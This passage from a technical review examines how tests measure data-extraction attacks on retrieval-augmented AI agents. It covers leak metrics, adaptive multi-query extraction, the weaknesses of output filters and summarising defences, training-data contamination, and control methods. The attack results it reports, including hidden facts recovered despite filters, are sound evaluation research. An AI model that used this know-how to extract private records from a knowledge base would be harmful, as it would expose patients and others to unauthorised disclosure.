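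1 − (1 − k/N)^Q

For 300 queries at a top-k of 5, this gives 77.8% coverage. The real attack covered 56.3% of the patient chatbot's passages and 34.5% of the tutor's, so its queries fetched the same passages much more often than random ones would have. The research assistant fetches three passages per query, or 900 in total, which is fewer than the number stored. Random fetching would have covered 59.4% of them, and the attack covered 32.9%.

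The run without a limit allowed far more fetches. Against the patient chatbot, 4,305 queries at a top-k of 5 made about 21,500 fetches, or more than 21 for every stored passage. Against the tutor, there were 49 fetches per passage. With that many attempts, leaked shares of 95.8% and 78.8% show that nothing in the system stopped an attacker who was willing to keep sending queries.

The patient chatbot leaked 86.8% of its knowledge base in the first 1,420 attacks, but only nine percentage points more in the remaining 2,885. Coşğun and colleagues also saw leakage slow when they reran the attack on their rebuilt agents. Between 1,000 and 2,000 queries, the leaked share rose from 43.1% to 61.0% on Mini-BioASQ and from 40.1% to 53.2% on Mini-Wikipedia.

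Now suppose the archive holds a million passages. That size is not extreme, since the Enron dataset alone has more than half a million messages, and a long message can fill several passages. An attack in the Pirates study ends as soon as a query returns stored text, so it can leak no more passages than the top-k, however many queries it takes. So 300 attacks at a top-k of 5 could leak at most 1,500 passages, or 0.15% of the archive. The 4,305 attacks that leaked almost all of the patient chatbot's knowledge base could leak at most 2.2% of this archive.

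The attacker would need about 4.3 million attacks to fetch each of the million passages 21 times on average. Preparing each query for the patient chatbot took about 13 seconds, or about 16 hours for the original run. Preparing the larger run would take 660 days on the same machine. An attacker with more machines could finish sooner, unless the service limited the number of queries.

These figures cap the share of an archive that leaks, but a small share of a large archive can still be a serious leak, such as 1,500 patient notes that make up 0.15% of a hospital's files. The number of leaked passages might also rise with the size of the archive. In the test, 300 attacks on the patient chatbot leaked only 562 passages, partly because the system kept fetching ones the attacker already had. A larger archive contains more new text, so the same number of attacks could obtain more passages while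 the leaked share fell. Testers should therefore report both the number of passages leaked and the share of the archive they represent.

The same arithmetic applies to *Connect the Dots*. With 1,000 queries and a top-k of 10, RAGCrawler covered an average of 49.4% of a 1,000-document sample of papers on COVID-19. The full collection has about 171,300 documents, and the same number of queries could fetch at most 10,000 of them, or 5.8%.

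Differences in top-k make comparisons harder still. In one of the 2024 studies that Qi and colleagues compare, each query fetched 20 passages from a sample of 1,000 medical dialogues, or 2% of the knowledge base. In Zeng and colleagues' study, each query fetched two passages from 200,000, or 0.001%, a share 2,000 times smaller.

Testers could avoid much of this guesswork by running the same attack on knowledge bases of, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 passages. If the number of queries is fixed, the target model writes the same number of answers at each size. The main extra work is embedding the added passages, which testers need to do only once.

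### What real archives contain

A larger sample of the same dataset would still differ from a real archive, partly because real archives contain a lot of repeated text. Clinicians often copy text from one note into the next. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined more than 104 million routine clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words repeated earlier documentation. About half of the repeated text came from notes by the same author and half from notes by other people. HealthCareMagic consists of separate dialogues, so there is no shared chart to copy from.

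Business and legal documents also contain a lot of repetition. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, used a language model to break passages into single facts and check whether each fact also appeared in another passage. They found repeats for 63.2% of facts in companies' annual reports, 49.7% in patents and 25.1% in US federal law, but only 1.4% in a Wikipedia collection of similar size.

Near-identical documents can slow an attacker down. If an archive holds seven versions of a contract, a query about it may fetch five of them and nothing else. The attack in the Pirates study also treats very similar passages as duplicates and moves on from subjects that keep producing them. In an archive full of old versions, it might abandon a subject too early or discard a later draft that changed only the price, which could be what the company wanted to hide.

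But repetition also gives the attacker more chances to learn the same fact. If a patient's diagnosis appears in ten notes and an attack leaks a random 20% of all notes, the chance that at least one of the ten leaks is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An attack that leaks a modest share of passages could therefore expose most of the important facts, an effect that a test on 1,000 carefully separated passages can't measure.

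Repeated and similar text also makes searches less precise. Cho and Lee tested how often a strong retriever's top ten passages contained everything needed to answer a question that combined four facts. The retriever succeeded on 66.4% of questions about the Wikipedia collection, but only 27.9% for patents, 8.5% for annual reports and 5.0% for federal law. An attacker looking for one particular passage would probably also miss it more often in archives with so much similar text.

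Sun and colleagues found the same crowding in real company data, though only from their own software firm. The average similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83, compared with 0.69 for a collection of web documents. A similarity of 1 means that two documents' embeddings point in the same direction.

Testers can imitate some of this repetition with public text. The annual reports, patents and laws that Cho and Lee used are public, but they contain no patient files or private correspondence. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an imitation company collection that includes successive versions of Wikipedia articles and research preprints. Removing exact repeats shrank the Wikipedia part by 42.1% and the preprints by 31.4%. This step would not have removed revisions that differed by a few words, so the amount of near-duplicate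 text was probably higher.

Public datasets also differ from company archives in their mix of documents. Sun and colleagues based the proportions in their artificial archive on those in real companies. Of its roughly 500,000 documents, about 395,000 are chat messages and emails, and only 5,000 are wiki pages and similar reference documents. Mini-Wikipedia and Mini-BioASQ therefore resemble about 1% of such an archive. The rest is informal and full of project codenames that an outsider would not know to ask about unless some had leaked.

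Even this archive is simpler than a real one. Sun and colleagues stored every document as plain text fields, which lose the structure of email replies, customer records with several linked contacts, and pages with embedded tables or images. Anyone building a real system has to decide how to handle such material. No query can leak attachments that the software skips, but converting them to text makes a signed contract as easy to fetch as the email it came with.

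Software that splits documents by length may cut a table of laboratory results in two, leaving the lower half without column headings. An attacker could obtain an exact copy of that half and still not know what the numbers meant. This problem does not arise with the three agents in the Pirates study, whose passages are all plain text.

Most archives also mix public and private material, sometimes within one passage. A company's note on a synthesis might contain four sentences of textbook chemistry and one giving the temperature that makes the process work. Di Maio and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring could count such a passage as leaked even if the private part did not leak. They had no labels to separate public text from private, and in the conference version they leave that distinction to future work.

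The missing labels make a leaked share hard to interpret even when every copied passage is complete. Suppose 100 of the tutor's 1,000 passages had contained private details. About 201 passages leaked after 300 attacks. They could have included all 100 private passages or none, and the reported leaked share would have been 20.1% either way.

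## Scoring a leak: copied text and disclosed facts

The share of passages counted as leaked depends on how a test defines a leak. Extraction tests usually count a passage as leaked once enough of its wording appears in the agent's output. This measures copying, but a patient is more likely to worry that a particular fact has reached someone who shouldn't have it. An agent can disclose that fact in different words, and it can also copy most of the passage but leave the fact out.

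### Passages fetched and passages copied

For a knowledge base of N passages, let F be the number of different passages that the system fetches during an attack, and L the number that leak. Then

coverage = F / N

leaked share = L / N

Qi and colleagues divide by the number of fetches instead, counting repeats. With Q queries and a top-k of k, their scores for an attack on the whole knowledge base are

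retrieval score = F / (Q × k)

combined score = L / (Q × k)

In the earlier hospital example, where coverage was 30% and the leaked share was 12%, the retrieval score is 60% and the combined score is 24%. The retrieval score is higher when fewer fetches are repeats, so it falls as an attack continues. When Di Maio and colleagues ran their attack on the patient chatbot without a limit, coverage reached 95.9%, but the retrieval score for that run would be only about 4.5%.

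Qi and colleagues score copying separately by comparing each answer with the passages the system fetched for it. They give each answer a match value between 0 and 1, with 0 for a refusal. The generation score is the sum of these values divided by the number of fetches.

Scoring retrieval and generation separately shows which stage a defence affects. Qi and colleagues ran the DGEA attack, which looks for passages unlike those it has already obtained, on a set of Vietnamese medical questions and answers. Without a defence, the retrieval score was 39.5% and the generation score, based on wording, was 99.0%. Discarding passages only weakly related to the query cut the retrieval score to 19.5%, but the model still copied everything it received. When the model was instead instructed to summarise, the retrieval score was 41.0% and the generation score fell to 12.9%. Either defence would lower the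 share of data leaked, but with the first, an attacker who can get a passage retrieved can still get it copied.

Reporting coverage alongside leaked share also helps when comparing attacks. Against the children's tutor in the Pirates study, Di Maio and colleagues' attack had a leaked share of 20.1% and coverage of 34.5%, while a rival that used a fixed list of questions had a leaked share of 20.6% and coverage of 22.1%. With a model that copied more readily, the attack with wider coverage would probably have had a much higher leaked share than its rival.

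The formula for the generation score affects such comparisons. Some attacks produce one answer that blends several passages, so Qi and colleagues join the passages and compute a single match value. The published formula still divides that value by the number of passages, k, so a blended answer can score at most 1/k. When such an attack gets a low generation score, this cap is part of the reason.

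### A 20-word patient record

The usual matching rule relies on ROUGE-L, a score that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for judging automatic summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. If the stored passage has m words, the output has n words and the shared sequence has s words, then

recall = s / m

precision = s / n

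F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2s / (m + n)

Di Maio and colleagues count a passage as leaked when ROUGE-L is at least 0.5, and several other studies use the same cut-off.

This invented record has 20 words: "Marta Olsen has chronic hepatitis B. She came to the clinic on Monday for a routine blood test at noon." The private facts are the patient's identity and her illness. Here is how three possible outputs would score.

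| Output | Recall | Precision | F1 | Leak at F1 of 0.5? | Private facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She came to the clinic on Monday for a routine blood test at noon. | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | Yes | Neither |
| Marta Olsen: hepatitis B. | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | No | Both |
| Marta Olsen is living with a long-term hepatitis B infection. | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 | No | Both |

The rule counts the harmless output as a leak and misses both harmful ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would flag all three, but only because this record is so short. If the record were a 200-word clinical note, an output containing only the four words that give the name and diagnosis would have an F1 of 0.04, too low for any workable cut-off to catch.

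An output can also pass the test while leaving out most of a passage. If it contains only words from the passage, in their original order, then s equals n, and F1 reaches 0.5 when n is m/3, a third of the passage's length. In principle, an attack could therefore have a leaked share of 100% and leave two-thirds of every passage undisclosed.

The same copied text can count as a leak if the rule uses ROUGE-L recall but not if it uses F1. If an agent copies a whole 20-word record into a 100-word answer, recall is 1 but F1 is only 0.33. Qi and colleagues name ROUGE-L but don't say which of the two they use. Di Maio and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting the output into passages before scoring. They use embeddings to pair each passage with the most similar stored passage, then calculate ROUGE-L for that pair.

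Other tests count an output as a leak if it repeats at least ten tokens (words or parts of words) in a row from the private text. Liu and colleagues list some of these tests in their survey of how 118 protection papers measured success. Applying this rule to Marta Olsen's record would probably give the same results, since only the harmless output contains a long run of copied text.

### Similar meaning, identifiers and successful queries

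Semantic similarity is the usual remedy for paraphrase. The tester converts the output and the stored passage into vectors, u and v, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning by the embedding model's measure. The score could flag the third output in the table, but it mostly reflects a text's topic. Changing "hepatitis B" to "hepatitis A" would probably barely move the score, although the diagnosis would be wrong.

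Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a paraphrase's similarity to its source is only a loose guide to how many facts it discloses. They scored two models' detailed paraphrases of protected documents. Average similarity to the source was modestly higher for Phi-4-14B (0.88) than for Qwen3-8B (0.79), but Phi-4-14B's paraphrases disclosed 46.0% of the facts the researchers checked for, compared with 14.6% for Qwen3-8B's.

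Counting personal identifiers comes closer to measuring harm. Software searches the output for names, phone numbers, email addresses and the like. A tester who knows what the knowledge base contains can calculate

identifier recall = stored identifiers that appear in the output / all stored identifiers

Many studies report a simpler count. In Liu and colleagues' list, one paper counts leaked patient names over 1,000 ordinary queries and 100 targeted ones, while another reports the share of documents that leaked any identifier. These figures are not comparable, and neither would include a leaked diagnosis. A search for phone numbers and email addresses finds nothing in "Marta Olsen: hepatitis B". A search for names finds Marta, but the count would be the same if the agent had said only that she visited on Monday.

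Counting identifiers can also make a defence look better than it is. If the tester uses the same patterns to delete identifiers from the output and then to search for leaks, the count will be zero no matter how much the agent discloses in other forms.

The per-query success rate is

success rate = successful queries / all queries

but studies define success in different ways. Qi and colleagues count a query if the system fetches at least one target passage and another language model judges the answer informative. The answer doesn't have to contain a secret, or any of the passage's wording. Zhang and colleagues' success rate, by contrast, requires the agent to reproduce more than about half of a fetched passage. Liu and colleagues found attack success rates or similar measures in 61 of their 118 papers. Depending on the paper, a low rate could mean that an attacker failed to extract personal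 details or failed to plant a false answer.

A success rate also ignores repetition. An attacker who obtains the same patient's note 100 times has a rate of 100% and one note.

### Nobody has marked the secrets

All these scores would be easier to interpret if someone had labeled the secret words in each passage. Public datasets lack these labels, and Di Maio and colleagues did not separate public text from private "since we do not have access to this kind of labeled data".

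With a real archive, a tester could correct this imprecise measure by reading a sample of the leaked passages and checking whether the copied words include the sensitive parts. A tester using stand-in data such as Wikipedia can't do this without first deciding which facts to treat as sensitive. Few studies take that step, so most results don't show whether the copied words are more like the clinic appointment or the diagnosis.

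### Copying stops and facts still leak

Liu and colleagues tested directly for disclosed facts by choosing the facts in advance. They assembled 192 documents, and people wrote three questions about each one that the document answered, which gave 576 facts to look for. The attacker never saw the questions. A fact counted as recovered if the exact answer appeared in the agent's output, whatever else the agent copied.

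The system fetched three documents per query. Qwen3-8B was the main target model. The researchers also tested Phi-4-14B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, but not every model went through every test. All are small by the standards of late 2026. Some documents carried a rule against quoting them. In a test on four small models without protection, between 64.1% and 89.1% of answers broke that rule by repeating at least 20 consecutive tokens from the source.

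The protections included an instruction to summarise, an access filter that removed documents the user was not allowed to see, and an output filter that deleted any run of eight tokens that matched a protected source.

In the main extraction test, the attacker had three queries per document and could adapt each one to the agent's earlier answers, refusals and deletions. The table shows results for the 40 documents that the system fetched when the attacker targeted them.

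| Target model | Protection | 20-token copying | Hidden facts recovered | Source document identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 55.0% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Output filter | 0.0% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Output filter and summarising | 0.0% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Output filter and access filter | 0.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 50.0% | 40.8% | 25.0% |
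| Qwen2.5-3B | Output filter | 0.0% | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Output filter and summarising | 0.0% | 14.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Output filter and access filter | 0.0% | 18.3% | 5.0% |

The output filter stopped all 20-token copying, but an attacker targeting Qwen3-8B still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts, compared with 60.0% without the filter. Measuring only copying would therefore have made the filter look completely effective.

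The score of zero for 20-token copies follows almost automatically from the filter's design, because the filter deletes eight-token copies and any 20-token copy contains one. In the test on four small models, 16% to 27% of answers still contained five-token copies even with the access filter and output filter combined, and a name or a short diagnosis can fit in five tokens.

With the filter on, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts from Qwen3-8B after one query, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 0.8%, 3.3% and 31.7%. The jump suggests that the type of query in the third round mattered more than the accumulation of answers. A one-query test would have missed nearly all of the disclosure. In 51 of the 118 papers in the survey, the attacker can send only one query, and in 11 the attacker can send several and adapt them to the agent's responses.

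The 48.3% measures how much the model disclosed once the system had fetched the right document, which happened for only 40 of the 96 documents the attacker pursued. Those 40 contained 120 hidden facts, of which the attacker recovered 58. If the other 56 yielded nothing, the attacker recovered about 20% of all the facts, a figure that also reflects failures to fetch the right document. With so few documents, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 36.7% to 60.8% with the filter and from 45.8% to 73.3% without it.

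The documents were Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, so every "hidden" fact was public. With the filter on, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the Wikipedia facts from Qwen3-8B but only 24.4% of the facts from the scientific papers. The model may have been able to give some of the Wikipedia answers without the documents, and the recovery rate includes these. The experiment is good evidence that a model can disclose facts without copying text, but much weaker evidence of how many facts an attacker would recover from medical notes.

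An extension with seven queries supports the main finding. In it, Liu and colleagues compared each attack with one in which the target document was missing, and counted only the difference. On Qwen3-8B, the instruction to summarise reduced 20-token copying by 36.2 percentage points but changed the recovery of hidden facts by only 0.8 points. For answers of at least four tokens, however, recovery fell by 16.3 points. Summarising seems to break up long answers but leave short ones, such as names and numbers, intact.

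### Checking the fact score against human judgement

Searching for exact answers also misses some disclosures. An agent that writes "a liver infection caused by the B virus" has disclosed Marta Olsen's diagnosis, but a search for "hepatitis B" would miss it. Two people independently rated 144 pairs of a source and an answer based on it, plus 48 pairs in which the answer came from a different source. They did not know which model or protection had produced each answer. The exact-answer score detected only 51.8% of the answers in which the raters saw some of the source's content, though it rarely raised a false alarm.

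In the raters' judgment, the output filter reduced the share of answers that revealed a substantial part of the source from 66.7% to 38.9% for Phi-4-14B and from 33.3% to zero for Qwen3-8B. Each of these percentages is based on only 18 answers. The zero is compatible with the 48.3% in the adaptive test because the raters judged how much of a whole document each answer revealed, and an attacker can collect three short facts over several answers without any one of them revealing much of the source.

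A simple measure of copied words matched the raters' judgements better than the fact score did, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.72. Much of that correlation came from answer length, since token count alone had a correlation of 0.84. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for length, the two measures were close, at 0.46 and 0.41. Copying scores therefore show fairly well how much of a document leaked, which may be all the owner of a proprietary archive needs, but they are unreliable for detecting a single short, damaging fact.

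### The right information in the wrong hands

Even a perfect fact score would leave out who received the fact. According to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaCI-Bench*, a set of tests of whether language models can apply privacy law, describe each flow by five features:

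- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information concerns
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition for sharing it, such as consent, confidentiality or a particular purpose

When Marta Olsen's agent gives her diagnosis to the doctor treating her, the subject is Marta, the information is her diagnosis, the recipient is her doctor and the purpose is treatment. This flow is appropriate. If the agent gives the same diagnosis to another patient, it is a leak, even though only the recipient and the purpose have changed.

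A match for a name or phone number does not prove a leak. *PrivaCI-Bench* gives the example of doctors, who may share sensitive records to treat a patient. A response can also leak private information without producing a match. "The woman who had the blood test at noon on Monday has hepatitis B" contains no name or number, but a colleague who drove her to the clinic would know who she was.

Most tests on stand-in data use a crude policy that treats everything as secret from everyone. This policy fixes four of the five features in advance: the agent is the sender, the attacker is the recipient, nobody has consented, and every stored passage is private.

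*PrivaCI-Bench* shows what labels for flows could look like. It sorts 6,351 cases into permitted, prohibited and not applicable, under European privacy law, the EU's AI Act and a US law on health information. The cases describe situations, so they could not fill a knowledge base, but a tester could borrow the labels. A tester should avoid copying how the cases under European privacy law were sourced. All the prohibited ones come from real legal decisions, while the permitted ones come from company privacy policies and generated examples, so a model might learn to tell them apart by style.

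Leaving the judgement to a language model would save work but add errors. On the AI Act cases, Mistral-7B-Instruct recognised at most 8% of the permitted ones but nearly all of those to which the law did not apply. Newer models may do much better, but a tester would need to check them against human decisions before using them to count leaks.

### What a stand-in would have to label

To measure disclosure, testers need a stand-in corpus with its secret facts marked, along with other ways of expressing each one. Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Privasis* that this is possible on a large scale with artificial text. Their dataset contains about 1.4 million invented records, including medical histories, legal documents and text messages. The records have an average of 39 labelled attributes each, such as a date of birth or a workplace.

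They used the labels to test how well models remove chosen attributes from a record. Resisting an attack is a different task, but the same scoring would suit it. The scoring checks for a leak in three steps. If the attribute's exact value appears in the edited text, that is a direct leak. Otherwise, another language model tries to guess the value from the edited text, and an exact guess is an inference leak. If the guess is wrong, the model guesses again from the original record. If the first guess is at least as close to the truth as the second, it counts as a proximity leak.

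Among the leaks in text edited by OpenAI's o3, 60.4% were direct. The extra steps caught the other 39.6%, which a search for exact values would have missed. Human reviewers agreed with 98% of the 140 proximity leaks they checked for that model.

A tester should also record which person each fact concerns, because one disclosure can be enough to do harm. In Kim and colleagues' easier test, GPT-5 protected 90.2% of attributes but only 73.9% of whole records. The instructions in their dataset named an average of 2.9 attributes to remove. If each attribute had an independent 90.2% chance of being protected, about 74% of records would have nothing disclosed. Under the same assumption, only about 13% of hospital files with 20 sensitive facts each would have nothing disclosed.

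The remaining labels concern access. For each fact, a tester has to record who may receive it, for what purpose and on what conditions, then give every test query an identified user. The score can then be

disclosure rate = facts disclosed to users not entitled to them / facts that those users were not entitled to

where the tester counts each pairing of a fact with a user separately. If Marta's doctor and a visitor both receive her diagnosis, the doctor's query adds nothing to either number, while the visitor's adds one to both.

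An agent that refuses every query would have a perfect disclosure rate because it discloses nothing. Kim and colleagues guard against the equivalent problem in edited records by also marking the attributes that must stay. For an agent, the matching check would measure how often entitled users, such as the doctor who needs Marta's diagnosis, get the facts they ask for.

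## Separating leaks from what the model already knew

An agent can correctly state a fact from a stored document without having used the document. If the knowledge base holds a Wikipedia passage on Marie Curie and the agent reports that she won two Nobel Prizes, a test that searches answers for stored facts counts this as a leak, even if the model learned the fact in training.

Contamination, the presence of the stand-in corpus in a model's training data, can make a leak look larger than it is. It can also help the attacker model, which may recognise the dataset and generate questions that an outsider would never think of. Neither problem would arise with hospital documents that had never been released.

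### Which datasets models have seen

The best evidence concerns the Enron emails. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) tested GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, three language models released by 2023. All three were trained on The Pile, a public corpus that includes Enron emails. Anyone who builds an Enron test around one of these models therefore knows in advance that it was trained on at least some of the "secret" emails.

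Wikipedia is also a common source of training text. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) lists it with GitHub and Reddit among the training sources that overlap with many test datasets.

The clearest case of a model trained on HealthCareMagic is Li and colleagues' ChatDoctor chatbot. The evidence that general-purpose models were also trained on it is only circumstantial. Copies of the consultations have been online for years, so a company collecting web text could easily have picked them up.

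Many developers no longer publish details of their training data, so a tester usually can't look up whether a model was trained on a particular text. The safe assumption is that the training data may include anything that was online before training ended. But a model can't necessarily reproduce a text it was trained on. Khaderi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models reproduce more of their training data when the model is larger, when the text appeared many times, and when the prompt supplies more of the original. An email that Enron staff forwarded to fifty colleagues is therefore a worse test item than one that stayed in a single mailbox.

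### How many studies run this risk

Evertz and colleagues looked for common mistakes in research on language models and security by reviewing 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers from a team of 15 independently checked each paper for nine problems. One was data leakage, which here mainly means that a model's training data includes test material, not that an agent reveals secrets.

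The paper gives two totals for contamination: 57% of the papers it reviewed, and a higher detailed count of 47 papers, or about 65%. The reviewers found contamination fully or partly present in 20 of the 47. They judged it only likely in the other 27, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Only 10 of the 47 papers discussed the problem. Neither total measures how many studies reached a wrong result because of it.

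To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues trained CodeT5+, a model for programming code, to recognise security flaws in three public collections of code. They set aside a fifth of each collection for testing, then added some of those test examples to the training data. Adding 20% of the test examples raised the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, by 0.08 to 0.11. The score continued to rise almost linearly as they added more.

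The researchers then checked whether seven widely used models had memorised one of these collections. They gave each model the first half of 100 programmers' notes describing code changes and of 100 pieces of code, and asked it to complete them. No model completed any of them, even when 75% word overlap counted as a match. The researchers also trained one model on 1,000 complete notes, in case it had memorised the text but tended not to recite it, and this made no difference. These results were surprising because the collection draws on some of the best-known open-source projects.

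Neither experiment used a knowledge base, and the gain of 0.08 to 0.11 is a poor guide to how far contamination would inflate a leak score. CodeT5+ trained on the added test examples ten times shortly before the test, whereas a large model may meet a given email once among billions of documents. The completion test is easier to apply here. A tester can give the target model half of each stored passage, with no knowledge base attached, and check whether it supplies the rest. But a model that fails this test may still know what the passage says. For example, it may know every fact in an article about Marie Curie without being able to reproduce one sentence of it.

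### Running the query again without the record

The most direct check is the removed-record control. The tester runs a query, takes the target document out of the knowledge base, and runs the same query again. If x is the fact or passage of interest, then

attributable leakage = P(x in output | record present) − P(x in output | record removed)

where each P is the probability that x appears in the agent's answer. The tester estimates it by repeating the query many times, or by running one query for each of many records. Liu and colleagues used this kind of control in their seven-query test.

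Here are two invented cases, each with 100 runs with the record and 100 without it.

| What the tester looks for | Record present | Record removed | Attributable leakage | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact, in any wording | 62 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 21 points | 34% |
| A long passage, word for word | 70 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 68 points | 97% |

The scores for leaked facts and copied passages look similar without the control. Applying it removes about two-thirds of the apparent fact leakage but barely changes the figure for copied passages. The fact result is also much less certain. If all the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the 21-point estimate of fact leakage is about 7 to 35, compared with 59 to 77 for the copied passage.

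The 21 points measure how much the record added in this test, but they probably understate what would happen with private data. In 41 runs out of 100, the agent would have stated the fact anyway, so the record could make a difference only in the other 59. It did so in 21 of them, a rate of

21 / 59 ≈ 36%

If the agent had no memory of the fact, 36% would be a better forecast than either 21% or 62%. This assumes that facts unknown to the model leak about as readily as known ones, which may be wrong if the unknown ones are more obscure. For the copied passage, the same calculation gives 68 / 98, or 69%, so it hardly matters which figure the tester reports.

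The difference between the two rows should hold quite generally. Contamination distorts scores for facts and meaning far more than scores for long verbatim copying. A fact may appear on hundreds of web pages in different words, and a model can learn it from any of them, but it can reproduce 200 words exactly only if it has memorised that particular text. Scores based on similar meaning are at least as exposed as fact scores, because a model's general knowledge of a subject often resembles the stored passage.

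An exact match does not always show a leak. Models may have memorised whole paragraphs of famous books, and an email address or phone number is short enough for a model to remember or even guess. A tester who counts personal details from the Enron emails therefore needs to control for what the model already knew as much as one who counts facts.

The control works only if removing the record removes the information. With the Enron emails, the tester must also remove any replies and forwarded copies that quote the message. Everything else should stay the same, including the query, the model version and the number of passages retrieved (top-k). The system will then fetch the next most similar passage in place of the missing one, and the prompt will be about as long as before.

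Removing records one at a time would be slow for an attack on a whole knowledge base. It is faster to split the collection into halves, A and B, and run the attack once on each. Anything from B that appears while only A is loaded must have come from outside the knowledge base, and vice versa. Two runs therefore provide a control for every record, although the queries will differ between runs if the attacker adapts to earlier answers.

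### Using text newer than the model

Another remedy is to use text written after the model's training ended. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Wikipedia in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*. (This is Zhenting Qi, not the Qi who led the extraction benchmark.) They loaded 1,165 English articles created after 1 November 2023, about 1.57 million words, into a knowledge base. They then attacked ten open models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters.

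The models copied a lot of text that they were unlikely to have seen before. ROUGE-L measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the fetched text, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The smallest Llama 2 chat model scored 80.4 and the largest 89.6, and nine of the ten models scored above 70. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to have memorised text to copy it from a knowledge base.

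Zhenting Qi and colleagues also repeated the test on the Harry Potter novels, which they suspected were in Llama 2's training data. Word overlap rose by an average of 9.4 points across three sizes of Llama 2, while BERTScore, a measure of similar meaning, rose by only 0.9. BERTScore was already between 94 and 97 on the Wikipedia articles and had little room to rise, so its smaller increase does not necessarily contradict the claim that memory distorts scores for meaning more than scores for copying. The models also had the relevant text in their prompts in both tests, so the comparison cannot show what they would have said without it.

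The Harry Potter test may show that models copy familiar text more accurately. The removed-record control would not correct for this, because familiarity helps only when the record is there to copy. A score for verbatim copying could therefore remain several points too high for a famous text, even after subtraction. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the attacker's questions changed along with the text. The Wikipedia test used 230 old questions that had little to do with the new articles, while the Harry Potter test used relevant questions written by GPT-4.

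The November 2023 date no longer helps with current models, because those articles have been online for about three years and a model released in 2026 was probably trained on many of them. Even in the original study, Qwen1.5 was a borderline case because it was released in February 2024. It also had the highest word overlap, at 99.2. Anyone repeating the test needs articles published after both the target and attacker models were trained, and has to replace them whenever a newer model is added.

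A new article can also contain old facts. Someone may write a Wikipedia page in 2026 about a bridge that opened in 1931, and the model may already know the opening date from other sources. A recent creation date is therefore good protection against memorised wording but weaker against remembered facts. To rule out remembered facts, the tester should use facts about events that happened after training ended, such as the result of a later election.

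New public text also tends to be the wrong kind for privacy tests. News stories, research papers and encyclopaedia articles appear every day, but new collections of company emails or patients' messages rarely do. A tester who needs personal details may do better with invented records, which no model can have seen before the test.

### Comparing answers with and without retrieval

Some methods look for the source of an answer by running the model with and without its knowledge base. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RePCS*, use this comparison to detect when a model ignores the passages it receives and answers from memory. At each position in an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. RePCS compares these probabilities with and without the fetched passages, using a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

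Z = Σ P_with × log(P_with / P_without)

The sum runs over the possible tokens at each position. If the passages change nothing, Z is zero. A low value suggests that the answer came from memory, and a high value suggests that the passages influenced it. To decide what counts as low, Le and colleagues calculate Z for 500 questions whose answers the model can't have memorised, and set the threshold so that 5% of those values fall below it.

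Le and colleagues tested RePCS on 10,000 questions about wireless networks. Half had answers that depended on new measurements (the "new" questions), and half had answers in an existing public dataset (the "memorised" questions). RePCS achieved an AUC of 0.918, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen memorised question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. But when the researchers set the threshold to catch 95% of the memorised questions, RePCS also flagged 35.8% of the new ones.

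That error rate is too high to decide whether a particular answer is a leak. The labels are also uncertain, because Le and colleagues treated a question as memorised if its answer was in the older dataset, which doesn't prove that any of the models had learned it. They describe the method as suitable for models whose inner workings are hidden, but it needs token probabilities, which a public chat window doesn't show.

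There is also a problem with the upper limit that Le and colleagues derive for Z when the passages have little influence. For an influence of 10%, the limit is about 0.006. Suppose that the model alone would give the surname Olsen a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that a passage with 10% influence raises it to about 10%. Z for that one word is then about 0.6, a hundred times the limit. Rare private names are the kind of word that produces this effect, so they should be easier to detect than the limit suggests.

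Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation*, compare finished answers instead, so they don't need probabilities. They send the same query to the agent and to an ordinary language model, then split both answers into sentences. For each of the agent's sentences, they find the closest match in the ordinary model's answer and score how similar the two are. They lower the score if the sentences contradict each other and raise it if one implies the other. A small classifier then labels low-scoring sentences as coming from the knowledge base.

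With Llama 2 as both the agent's model and the comparison model, the method found most of the sentences in the answers that came from the knowledge base: 93.33% on HealthCareMagic, 91.67% on the Enron emails and 83.33% on Natural Questions. The researchers used only 30 queries per dataset and tested on 30% of the resulting sentences, so a difference of a few sentences would change the percentages noticeably. Using a different comparison model lowered the HealthCareMagic figure to between 86% and 89%.

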